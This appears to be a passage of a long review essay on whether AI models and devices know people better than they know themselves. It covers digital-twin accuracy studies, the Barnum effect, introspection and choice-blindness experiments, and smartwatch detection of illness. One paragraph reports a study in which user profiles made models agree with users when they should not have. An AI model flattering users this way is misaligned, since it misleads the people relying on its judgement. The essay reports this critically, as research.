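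*Before You Say It* (2026) describes a model that uses recordings of people's everyday conversations to predict what they will say next. Its predictions scored 0.60 on average when it extracted patterns from a person's past behaviour before predicting, 0.50 when it only had the past conversations in its context, and 0.46 when it had no personal data. Another language model assigned these scores, so they are less reliable than a count of correct answers. If the speakers also predicted their own remarks, researchers could check which prediction was right whenever the two differed.

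## Telling knowledge of a person from knowledge of people in general

A digital twin can match most of someone's answers just by giving the most common answer to each question. The claim therefore depends on the person-specific gain, which is the accuracy a model gains from data about the individual, beyond what it achieves with base rates and demographics.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured this gain in 19 new preregistered studies. The 1,784 participants had all previously answered questions for the *Twin-2K-500* dataset. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions with different amounts of information about each participant.

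| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question but no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 personal answers, including the demographic facts | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy score gives partial credit for close answers. On this measure, the twins with the most data beat random answers by 0.119. The model achieved 0.105 of that, or 88%, with no personal data. Demographic facts added 0.012, or 10%. The hundreds of other answers added 0.002, or about 2%, which was not statistically significant.

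Partial credit helps explain why a model can do so well without knowing anyone. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 7. Random guesses score 0.62 on average, while answering 4 every time scores 0.71. Real answers usually cluster around a few options, and a model that can predict where they cluster will do better still.

The twins stayed close to these common answers even when they had a person's full data. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from those of the model without personal data. Their answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

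To check whether the language model was using the personal data poorly, Peng and colleagues compared it with XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. For each outcome, they trained XGBoost on some participants' real answers and tested it on others'. Even when XGBoost was trained on 650 people and given all the personal data, its predictions correlated with people's answers at less than 0.29. The personal data barely improved its accuracy either. So part of the problem is that 500 survey answers contain little information about how someone will answer an unrelated question.

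Other data may contain more information about a person, as the interview results in Park's study suggest. A better model might also help, but changing the model made little difference in the Columbia study. The team tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest average correlation from any version was 0.232.

### Ranking people and matching their answers

Personal data looks more useful when measured by correlation than by accuracy. Adding the hundreds of personal answers raised the average correlation by about a third, from 0.145 to 0.197, but barely changed accuracy.

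Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people of similar age and background who rate how little control they feel they have. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, so each is one point off. Twins with full data might answer 3 and 5, which are also one point off but correctly show which person feels less in control. In the real data for this question, full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

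Ranking people correctly is enough for a company that wants to know which customers are most likely to accept an offer. Someone who wants to know how they will feel in a new city needs an accurate prediction, and the personal data added almost nothing to accuracy. The improvement in ranking was also small in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.197 explains about 4% of the differences between people, compared with 2% for the demographic twins.

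Even the model with no personal data had a correlation above zero, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's predictions changed with the wording.

### Normative and distinctive accuracy

The Columbia team took one question at a time and correlated the twins' answers with people's answers across all participants. Park and colleagues' figures for the Big Five came from taking one person at a time and correlating across the five traits. The second method tends to give higher figures, because some traits have higher average scores than others. Here is an invented example on a scale from 1 to 5:

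| Trait | Average person | This person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Extraversion | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Agreeableness | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Neuroticism | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |

If a model gave everyone the average person's scores, those scores would correlate with this person's at 0.72. But the model could not distinguish between people, because it would give everyone the same score on any single trait.

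Psychologists met this problem long before language models. In 1955 Lee Cronbach showed that a single score for how well someone judges others mixes several abilities, including knowing what people are like on average and knowing how individuals differ. Jeremy Biesanz's social accuracy model, published in 2010, separates these two with a regression across many traits or questions:

judgement = a + N × average score + D × (this person's score − average score) + error

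Normative accuracy (N) is how closely the judgement follows the average person's profile. Distinctive accuracy (D) is how closely it follows the ways this person differs from that profile. The model that gives everyone the average profile has an N of 1 and a D of 0.

Distinctive accuracy still differs from person-specific gain, because age, sex or education can predict some of a person's departures from the average. Researchers can remove the part these traits predict by replacing the average person in the equation with the average for people of the same background.

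Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, made this kind of comparison for 14,000 people from 28 European countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a profile of each person, including their country and personal values, and had the models predict the person's answers to 15 attitude questions. The researchers also estimated the typical answer for people with each profile. The models' predictions correlated with this typical answer at 0.59 and 0.55, but with the person's actual answer at only 0.28 and 0.26.

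The profiles explained 19% of the variance in people's own answers, and the rest depended on things the profiles left out. Even a model that predicted the typical answer for every profile exactly would therefore have reached a correlation of only √0.19, or about 0.44, with individuals' answers. Running the models repeatedly did not reproduce the missing variation, because their answers varied far less between runs than answers varied among real people with the same profile.

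Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, had GPT-4o imitate 177 people on a questionnaire that measured 91 psychological characteristics. Adding Big Five scores to the demographic profiles made the model's answers vary much more from person to person, but only modestly improved how well they matched the people being imitated.

### Four controls

A researcher who claims that a model knows individuals should be able to show that its accuracy survives four comparisons:

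| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty profile | Gives the model the question and no personal data | The model is giving common answers |
| Demographics only | Gives it only facts such as age, sex and education | The model is relying on group averages |
| Someone else's profile | Gives it another person's data | Any detailed profile would have the same effect |
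| People far from the average | Scores unusual people separately | The model works only for typical people |

The Columbia twins passed the first of these tests by a small margin and failed the second on accuracy. The best example of the third test so far is the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-4o did far worse with somebody else's interview than with the person's own.

The same control helps in studies of how personal data changes a chatbot's replies. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators who knew nothing about a user preferred the reply written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons. The share fell to 54.8% when they saw the profile. Replacing it with a scrambled profile removed 57% of that shift, so the remaining 43% did not depend on who the user was.

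A model can pass this control and still be wrong about the person. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often models agreed with users when they shouldn't have. A profile of the user raised the rate by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question, while a profile of somebody else had no significant effect overall. The models were therefore flattering users based on information specific to them.

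*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) shows why a model's accuracy should be measured separately for unusual people. The researchers gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each person. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, lower than the 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population survey.

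But a random draw is easy to beat, for the same reason that a single stranger's rating is a noisy forecast. GPT-4's error was 0.58 without the posts, so reading them lowered it by only 0.08. A smaller model, Gemma, had a slightly lower error without the posts (0.47) than with them (0.49).

The average also hid large differences between people:

| Person's openness | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
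| Lowest quarter | About 1.1 |
| Middle half | About 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | About 0.2 |

Most of the 125 people were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that tended to predict high openness would be right about most of them but badly wrong about the least open. More text did not reliably reduce the errors. The study tested GPT-4 and three small open models, all well behind current ones. Newer models may do better, but their average scores could hide the same problem.

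In the Columbia study, the twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political views, higher incomes and more education. Their average accuracy therefore probably overstates how well a twin would predict someone outside these groups.

### Feeling known

People are poor judges of whether a description is specific to them. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality profile, which he had taken mostly from an astrology book sold at a newsstand, and told each student that he had written it for them. According to *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a review of this research, the students rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and only five of them gave it less than 4.

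When people accept vague, general descriptions as personal ones, psychologists call it the Barnum effect. Forer's profile had normative accuracy, since much of it was true of most students, but it could not have had distinctive accuracy. Forer warned that such approval cannot show that a personality test works.

Fortune-tellers exploit the same effect. 18Forty's *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem* lists the psychologist Ray Hyman's 1977 advice for convincing strangers that you know all about them. It includes studying polls and surveys, flattering the client and getting them to talk about themselves. The article points out that chatbots do most of these things without being asked.

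Researchers have repeated Forer's experiment with algorithms. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, participants answered dummy questions and received a personality report that they believed an algorithm had written. Everyone received the same report, and participants rated its accuracy at 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 9.

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and a personality test. People who received a favourable prediction from the AI rated its validity at an estimated 5.1 out of 7, and those who received an unfavourable one rated it about 1.2 points lower. Participants believed the AI more than the astrology, but those who believed one also tended to believe the other. People who scored higher on a test of analytical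 thinking were no more sceptical.

People can overrate the accuracy of a profile even when it is based on real data about them. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 33 people received one set of Big Five scores from conversations with a chatbot and another from a standard questionnaire. They rated both sets as about equally accurate, at around 4 out of 5 for each trait. But the two sets correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58, so at least one must have been fairly inaccurate for many people.

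Researchers have studied this effect mostly at universities, and it may be weaker elsewhere. Hunt and Biggs (2011) found in *Gullibility and Psychometrics* that employees were less willing to accept false descriptions of themselves than earlier studies had suggested.

A better test would be to have people pick out their own profile from several. A model could write one profile of the person and four of other people with a similar background, all in the same style and without identifying details. Someone choosing at random would pick their own profile 20% of the time, and people would do no better than that if the profiles contained only general descriptions that suited everybody.

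The other profiles have to be plausible. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people easily recognised an "Anti-User", a persona designed to be unlike them, but they might also have preferred a description of the average person to the Anti-User. Recognising a profile also shows only that it matches how the person sees themselves. A person might reject a profile that correctly described something they didn't know about themselves.

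### Models trained on one person's history

Most of the models so far learned from many people and then adjusted their predictions to one person. Beck and Jackson (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, built a separate model for each person from that person's history alone. They followed 104 students, most for about two weeks, and sent them short surveys several times a day about their mood, situation and what they had done in the past hour. Each student completed 57 surveys on average.

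The researchers trained the model on the first three-quarters of each student's surveys and tested it on the last quarter. The model used each survey to predict whether the student would report being lonely, procrastinating or studying in the next one, about four hours later. Average accuracy was about 87% for loneliness, 82% for procrastination and 78% for studying.

These figures should be compared with each person's own base rate rather than the base rates used so far. If a student is lonely in one survey out of ten, predicting "not lonely" every time is right 90% of the time. The AUC is more informative here because it measures how well the model distinguishes a student's lonely hours from their other hours. The averages ranged from about 0.63 to 0.76, depending on the outcome and the method, so on average the models could partly predict when a student's behaviour would change, though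 for some students they did no better than chance.

The models learned patterns specific to each student. No mood or situation was among the five best predictors for most of the students, and no two students had the same set of predictors in the procrastination models that the researchers compared. A model that had learned only the average pattern could not distinguish a student who procrastinates when bored from one who procrastinates when anxious.

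The final quarter of the 57 surveys contains only about 14 predictions per student. The researchers tried six sets of predictors for each student and reported the best, which makes the results look better than if they had chosen one set in advance. They also left out students who almost always or almost never reported an outcome. Running each student's model on another student's surveys would be a useful further check.

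Beck and Jackson did not ask the students to make predictions about themselves. A student with an exam tomorrow knows that they will probably be studying in four hours, and they may know just as well that Sunday evenings make them lonely. These models are the closest thing so far to a machine with knowledge of one particular person, but nobody has shown that they contain anything the person doesn't already know.

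### When base rates beat a self-forecast

A defender of the claim could reply that knowledge of people in general is still knowledge, and that someone who wants an accurate forecast has no reason to care where it comes from. Suppose again that 20 of 100 people who move to another city for a job leave it within a year. A model that knows nothing about them gives everyone a 20% chance of leaving, while all 100 are certain that they will stay. One common score for such forecasts is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The model scores

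0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

and the people score 0.20. The model wins without having learned anything about any of them, much as the students who estimated how many of their peers would buy a daffodil came closer than the peers themselves.

Language models may be particularly good at this. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that AI models predict social norms, which concern people in general, more accurately than individual people do. Suchecki and Florès also cite psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 finding that simple rules applied consistently to a few facts tend to beat people's overall judgement, even when the rules weight those facts imperfectly.

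The reply is right about the prediction reading of the claim, which requires only that a model forecast what people will do more accurately than they do themselves, whatever the forecasts are based on. The reply does not support the insight reading, because a model that would give the same answer about a stranger has not identified anything about this person's traits or motives.

If a model's advantage comes only from base rates, it is also easy to remove by telling people those rates. Once the job-seeker learns that one in five people in their position leave within a year, they can start from 20% and adjust for what they know about themselves, such as the sister who has fallen ill in the other city. To test whether a model has an advantage beyond the base rate, researchers should show people that figure before asking for their self-forecasts.

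## Experiments on whether people know their own reasons

On the insight reading of the claim, a model might know why someone did something better than that person does. Some psychology experiments seem to make this plausible, because their participants confidently gave mistaken explanations of their own choices.

In the basic design, an experimenter varies one thing that might affect a choice, such as where an item lies on a table, and measures how much difference it makes. The experimenter then asks the participants why they chose as they did and compares their answers with the measured effect, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. If position made a large difference and nobody mentions it, their explanations have left out a cause.

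### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

The most famous of these experiments appear in a review by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

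In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the average frequency of the related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

People also named causes that had no effect. Students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby, and some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

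Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by examining what went on in their minds. People's explanations are therefore right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

If so, somebody who wasn't there should give much the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application and judge the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The participants then said how each fact had influenced them. Observers who had never seen the application said how they thought each fact would influence such a judgement.

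| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with measured effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The observers did as well as the participants on intelligence, where their guesses correlated with the measured effects at 0.98, and about as badly on everything else. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a correct explanation counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

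### Objections to the early experiments

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. They also acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

A deeper problem is that these experiments measured effects on groups. If a word pair raises the share of people who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway. A student in that half who explains her answer with "My mother uses Tide" may be right about her reason, but the experiment cannot show which students are in that half. The correlations in the table compare group averages, so they don't show how well any individual knew her own reasons either. They are also imprecise, because each is based on only five facts.

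*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper can notice that she is comparing the stockings and that one pair seems better. But she couldn't learn by introspection whether she would have preferred a different pair if somebody had rearranged the table.

Later research gives some support for the effect of position itself. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* found a preference for the right in two field studies. But it also describes supermarket research by Christenfeld in which shoppers took 52% of items from the middle of three rows. An observer who had learned the rule "people choose the right-most item" would have been wrong about those shoppers.

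### Explaining a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch people giving false explanations for their choices. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

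Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was at most 26% when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. The effect was just as strong when the two faces looked less alike, but participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps.

Most participants explained these choices as readily as their real ones. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain the two sets of explanations were. Some people gave explanations that cannot be true, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had. For example, they said they had chosen a woman for her dark hair when they had chosen the blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face.

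One objection is that participants noticed the swap and kept quiet. Johansson said that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out, according to BPS Research Digest. Moore and Haggard raised the objection again in 2006, and Hall, Johansson and colleagues replied to them in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006).

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) makes the objection much stronger. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture eight times. They reported 56% of these swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and rarely picked out a trial without a swap. Ten people had said nothing during the experiment, and nine of them had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of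 the ten admitted to giving reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen, so those explanations are evidence of politeness rather than of poor self-knowledge.

A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white faces like those in earlier studies. Participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time but could later identify only 29% of the rest. They may have missed the others or forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Their pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they reported nothing. The researchers interpret this as a sign that participants had noticed the swaps, while an earlier team attributed the same reaction to mental effort.

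Choice blindness therefore seems to be real in some cases but less common than the original 13% suggests. It is also weaker for choices that matter to people. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and another in which adults caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct. Even people who miss a swap may keep their original preference. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 62% of the responses from people who had missed a change still followed their first preference.

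### A hundred choices between homes

An experiment that collects many choices from each person can measure what influences that person, rather than the average member of a group. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. In the film study, participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

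The researchers assumed that people choose by comparing the total value of each option:

value of an option = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is how high the option scores on an attribute and w is the weight the person gives that attribute. If someone keeps choosing the larger home however bad its kitchen is, size must have a large weight for them and the kitchen a small one. A computer searched for the weights that best reproduced each person's choices.

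People often take shortcuts, so the researchers also fitted simpler methods, such as choosing by a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute that matters. Only 40% of participants appeared to use the full formula. The researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers with known weights, and it recovered those weights correctly.

After their last choice, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. Another group of people, the observers, each saw all the choices of one participant and tried to work out the weights. They earned more money if they were more accurate, while the participants had no such incentive. These are the average correlations with the fitted weights:

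| Who reported or guessed the weights | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| The person who made the choices | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| An observer who saw those choices | About 0.63 | About 0.32 |

A second study of homes, with new choices for each participant, found a correlation of 0.86. Some participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

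Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three expected one as high as 0.80. The scientists were right about a harder question, whether people could say which shortcuts they had used. They predicted that 36% would get this completely right, and 35% and 36% did in the two studies of homes. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

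These participants explained their choices better than observers did, so they passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They may have relied on memories of earlier choices rather than introspection, although people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. For a comparison with an AI model, their advantage over observers matters more than its source.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and asked them about attributes that were listed in front of them. They randomised which home came first and did not ask whether position had mattered. Someone could know exactly how much they cared about the kitchen and not know that they tended to pick the home on the right. In everyday decisions nobody lists the attributes, so people may know less well how much weight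 they give each one.

### The missing premise

People are sometimes wrong about their reasons, but an outsider knows those reasons better only if the outsider is right where the person is wrong.

Suppose people correctly name the main cause of a choice in 60 cases out of 100. An outsider who gets 12 of the other 40 right has identified causes that they missed, but is more accurate overall only if also right in more than 48 of the 60. Someone who relies on the outsider also has to know which cases the people got wrong. The people's own confidence may not help with this, since people explained the swapped faces as confidently as their real choices.

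The classic experiments don't support this premise. Observers in the job applicant study made the same mistakes as the participants, and observers who saw people's choices of homes and films did worse than the people who made those choices. A language model learns from human writing, which contains the same plausible explanations that misled the observers, so it might well say that someone who named Tide as a detergent did so because their mother used it.

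The premise is more likely to hold if the outsider has information that the person lacks or has not examined. Nisbett and Wilson describe people with insomnia who blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked smaller causes, such as an overheated bedroom or irregular hours. A device that recorded temperature and sleep for several months might show that a person slept worse on warm nights. To establish that heat was the cause, someone would still have to cool the bedroom and see whether the person slept better.

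A computer could also easily have beaten the participants in the study of homes. If it had run the researchers' own analysis on a person's 100 choices, it would have matched the fitted weights perfectly, because that analysis produced them. To test it fairly, researchers would have to score it on choices it had not seen.

### An experiment that would supply it

A fair test could use someone who is looking for a flat in a new city. The researchers show this person 200 pairs of flats and vary ordinary attributes, such as the rent and the journey to work. They also vary things that people rarely count as reasons, such as which flat appears first, and include some details that they expect to have no effect. One of the two flats, picked at random, carries a "popular" badge. The effect of the badge on this person is

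effect = share of choices in which they pick the flat with the badge − 50%

If they pick it 60% of the time, the effect is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. With only 30 choices, the standard error would be about 9 points, too large to distinguish a 10-point effect from chance.

The person and the model then estimate every effect separately. The researchers can let both study half of the choices and calculate the measured effects from the other half. A human observer who has studied the same half should also take part. If the model does better than the person but no better than the observer, its advantage comes from looking at the record from outside, which a friend could also do.

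The model should make its estimates both with the person's past conversations and with an empty profile. At least some of the influences should be new, because a model that has read about the stocking study could name position as a cause without working it out.

The added-information test can then show whether the person and the model each identified effects that the other missed. Even if the model's explanations were clearly more accurate, the result would apply only to choices that people can repeat many times. People can't repeat a big decision such as accepting a job offer in this way, so researchers would have no measured effects to compare an explanation with.

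### What language models have done so far

Two recent studies come close to this design. In *Worth the Weight*, people and language models each chose between homes with six attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o was less accurate about itself than people were about themselves, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) found that training models on examples of accurate self-reports also made their reports about other choices more accurate. Both studies tested what a model knows about its own choices, which is a different ability from knowing why a person chose something.

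In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, participants chose between gambles and explained each decision in their own words (TU Dresden, 2026). A language model then matched their explanations to a list of possible reasons. The reasons it identified fitted the participant's choice in 95% of trials. These reasons also showed more about how people decided than the choices alone did.

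This is good evidence that people's explanations contain real information, but the model got the reasons from the people themselves. A reason can also fit a choice without causing it, as "My mother uses Tide" fits the answer "Tide". *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) likewise argues against crediting language models with explaining decisions.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the measure. It used data from 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities mattered to them in a chatbot's answers and then rated answers from 21 models. People who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that other people saw as strong on it. But they did not favour answers that scored higher on text-based measures of the same quality. Although those measures may have missed what people meant, a researcher with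 only the second result might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

Personal information also did little to help predict which answers people would choose. It improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved it by 1.11 points.

None of these studies asked a person and a model to explain that person's choices and then scored both explanations against measured effects. The premise that a model is right where people are wrong about their own reasons therefore remains untested.

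### Reasons, feelings and wants

People can be wrong about why they want something and still be right that they want it. A job-seeker who talks about the salary but mainly wants to get away from their manager still wants the job. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the causes of their choices, but accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do.

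The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that people also make large mistakes about their current experience, including their emotions and how much of what they see is clear. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who has debated him, agrees that casual reports are often unreliable but thinks that careful interviews about moments picked at random by a beeper can produce accurate reports. Even if Schwitzgebel is right, we would still need evidence that a model is right where the person is wrong, and a feeling is harder to check independently than the effect of a badge.

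In *AI and My Values*, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. One came from a standard questionnaire, and a language model had inferred the other from their conversations. A quarter of the participants thought the model's chart was more accurate. In one case, the model gave national security 2 out of 6 for a man who had rated it 5, apparently because he had not talked about it. The study's only standard for accuracy was the participants' own opinions, so it could not have shown that the model was right and a participant wrong.

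Past attitudes are easier to check. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote an essay against their own opinion and then moved towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion instead of the one they had recorded at the time. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. The essay writers could report their current attitude but did not know it had changed.

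An assistant that had kept the students' earlier answers would not have made their mistake. If our job-seeker says they have always wanted to leave their home town, two years of conversations might show that the idea first came up after a quarrel with their manager. That would correct their memory, as an old diary could, but it would not prove that the quarrel made them want to leave.

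## Detecting illness and mental states before the person notices

If a watch indicates that someone's heartbeat is irregular but they feel fine, a doctor can settle the question with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Disputes about a person's reasons or feelings are rarely settled so clearly. Researchers can therefore test the claim most cleanly on illness, because they can check predictions against a stroke or a confirmed diagnosis, which neither the person nor the model controls.

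What a person already knows when an early warning arrives can vary. Some conditions cause no sensation, so nobody could notice them without an instrument. In other cases, people feel a change but don't recognise it as illness. For example, someone who walks more slowly than last year may blame age. Sometimes people know what is wrong but haven't told anyone.

Detecting a condition that a person can't feel has little to do with self-knowledge in the ordinary sense. Blood tests have long done this, and nobody concludes that they know patients better than patients know themselves. The claim that a model knows a person better is stronger when the model correctly interprets a change that the person felt but misread. If it detects something the person was hiding, it has only learned what they already knew.

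### Irregular heartbeats

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often comes and goes, and it is a major cause of stroke. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial called EQUAL with 437 people in the Netherlands who were 65 or older and had a raised risk of stroke. Of these, 219 received an Apple Watch for six months and 218 received their usual care. Doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 21 people with a watch (9.6%) and 5 people without one (2.3%).

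According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, all the atrial fibrillation cases in the usual-care group had symptoms, but 57% of those in the watch group had none. Most of the watch's advantage therefore came from episodes the person had no way of noticing. Patients may have prompted some of the other detections themselves, because the researchers had told them to record an ECG with the watch whenever they felt symptoms, as well as when it alerted them.

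Of the 37 people with at least one watch recording that first looked like atrial fibrillation, 20 (54%) turned out to have it. The trial couldn't measure sensitivity, the share of real cases that a test catches, because most participants had no second monitor to show which cases the watch missed. In another trial, of patients who had recently had a stroke, sensitivity depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long people wore the device (Uhe, 2026, *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*).

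A watch's accuracy also depends on who wears it. *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes an algorithm with a sensitivity of 98% in patients having a procedure to restore their heart rhythm. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly cleared, was 90%. Among outpatients who reported having atrial fibrillation, both figures fell to about 68%.

### Why most alerts can be false

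Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the condition is rare. Suppose 10,000 people use one for a condition that 1% of them have, and that it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are right, or about 15%. The general formula is

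share of alerts that are right = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

where p is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. With the same detector, 67% of alerts would be right if 10% of people had the condition, but fewer than 2% if one person in a thousand did. The algorithm that scored 68% on both measures would be right in only about 2% of its alerts at a prevalence of 1%.

An alert that is right 15% of the time is still worth checking, since it raises the person's estimated risk from 1% to 15%. But if the condition causes no symptoms, someone who dismissed the alert because they felt fine would be right 85% of the time.

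An alert can be much more informative when combined with what the person has noticed. Suppose the condition does cause a symptom, which is five times as common in people with the condition as in those without it, and that the detector's errors are unrelated to the symptom. Someone with both the alert and the symptom then has a 48% chance of having the condition (odds of 450 to 495). Based on the symptom alone, the chance would be 5%.

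Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before an alert, but they will then miss more cases. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* summarises the Apple Heart Study, an older study of 419,297 people in which only 0.52% received an alert. Of the 450 who later returned a usable ECG patch, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. The other alerts may still have been correct, because an irregular rhythm could have stopped before the patch arrived. The ECG confirmed 84% of the alerts that people received while wearing the patch.

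### Parkinson's disease before the diagnosis

Parkinson's disease is a better test of self-knowledge because it gradually changes how people move, and they may feel some of those changes. In *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson's disease diagnosis*, Pelicioni, Waller and colleagues (2026) analysed a week of wrist-sensor recordings from 73,294 people without the disease, 314 of whom were later diagnosed. The data came from UK Biobank, a long-term health study of about 500,000 volunteers.

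| Time from recording to diagnosis | Average steps per day |
|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 6,370 |
| 81 to 119 months | 5,585 |
| 61 to 80 months | 5,397 |
| 41 to 60 months | 4,719 |
| 1 to 40 months | 4,043 |

The people who developed Parkinson's were about seven years older on average, which probably explains part of the difference. After the researchers accounted for age and sex, step counts were clearly lower only in the five years before diagnosis, but maximum walking speed was already lower in the group furthest from diagnosis.

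These are differences between groups that overlap a great deal. Step counts had a standard deviation of about 2,700 among people who did not develop the disease, so a person who takes 5,000 steps a day is well within the normal range. *Transition dynamics modeling of pre-trained accelerometry representations for time to diagnosis* (Xie, Xue and Wang, 2026) also found that average movement differed much less from normal in the years before a diagnosis than after it.

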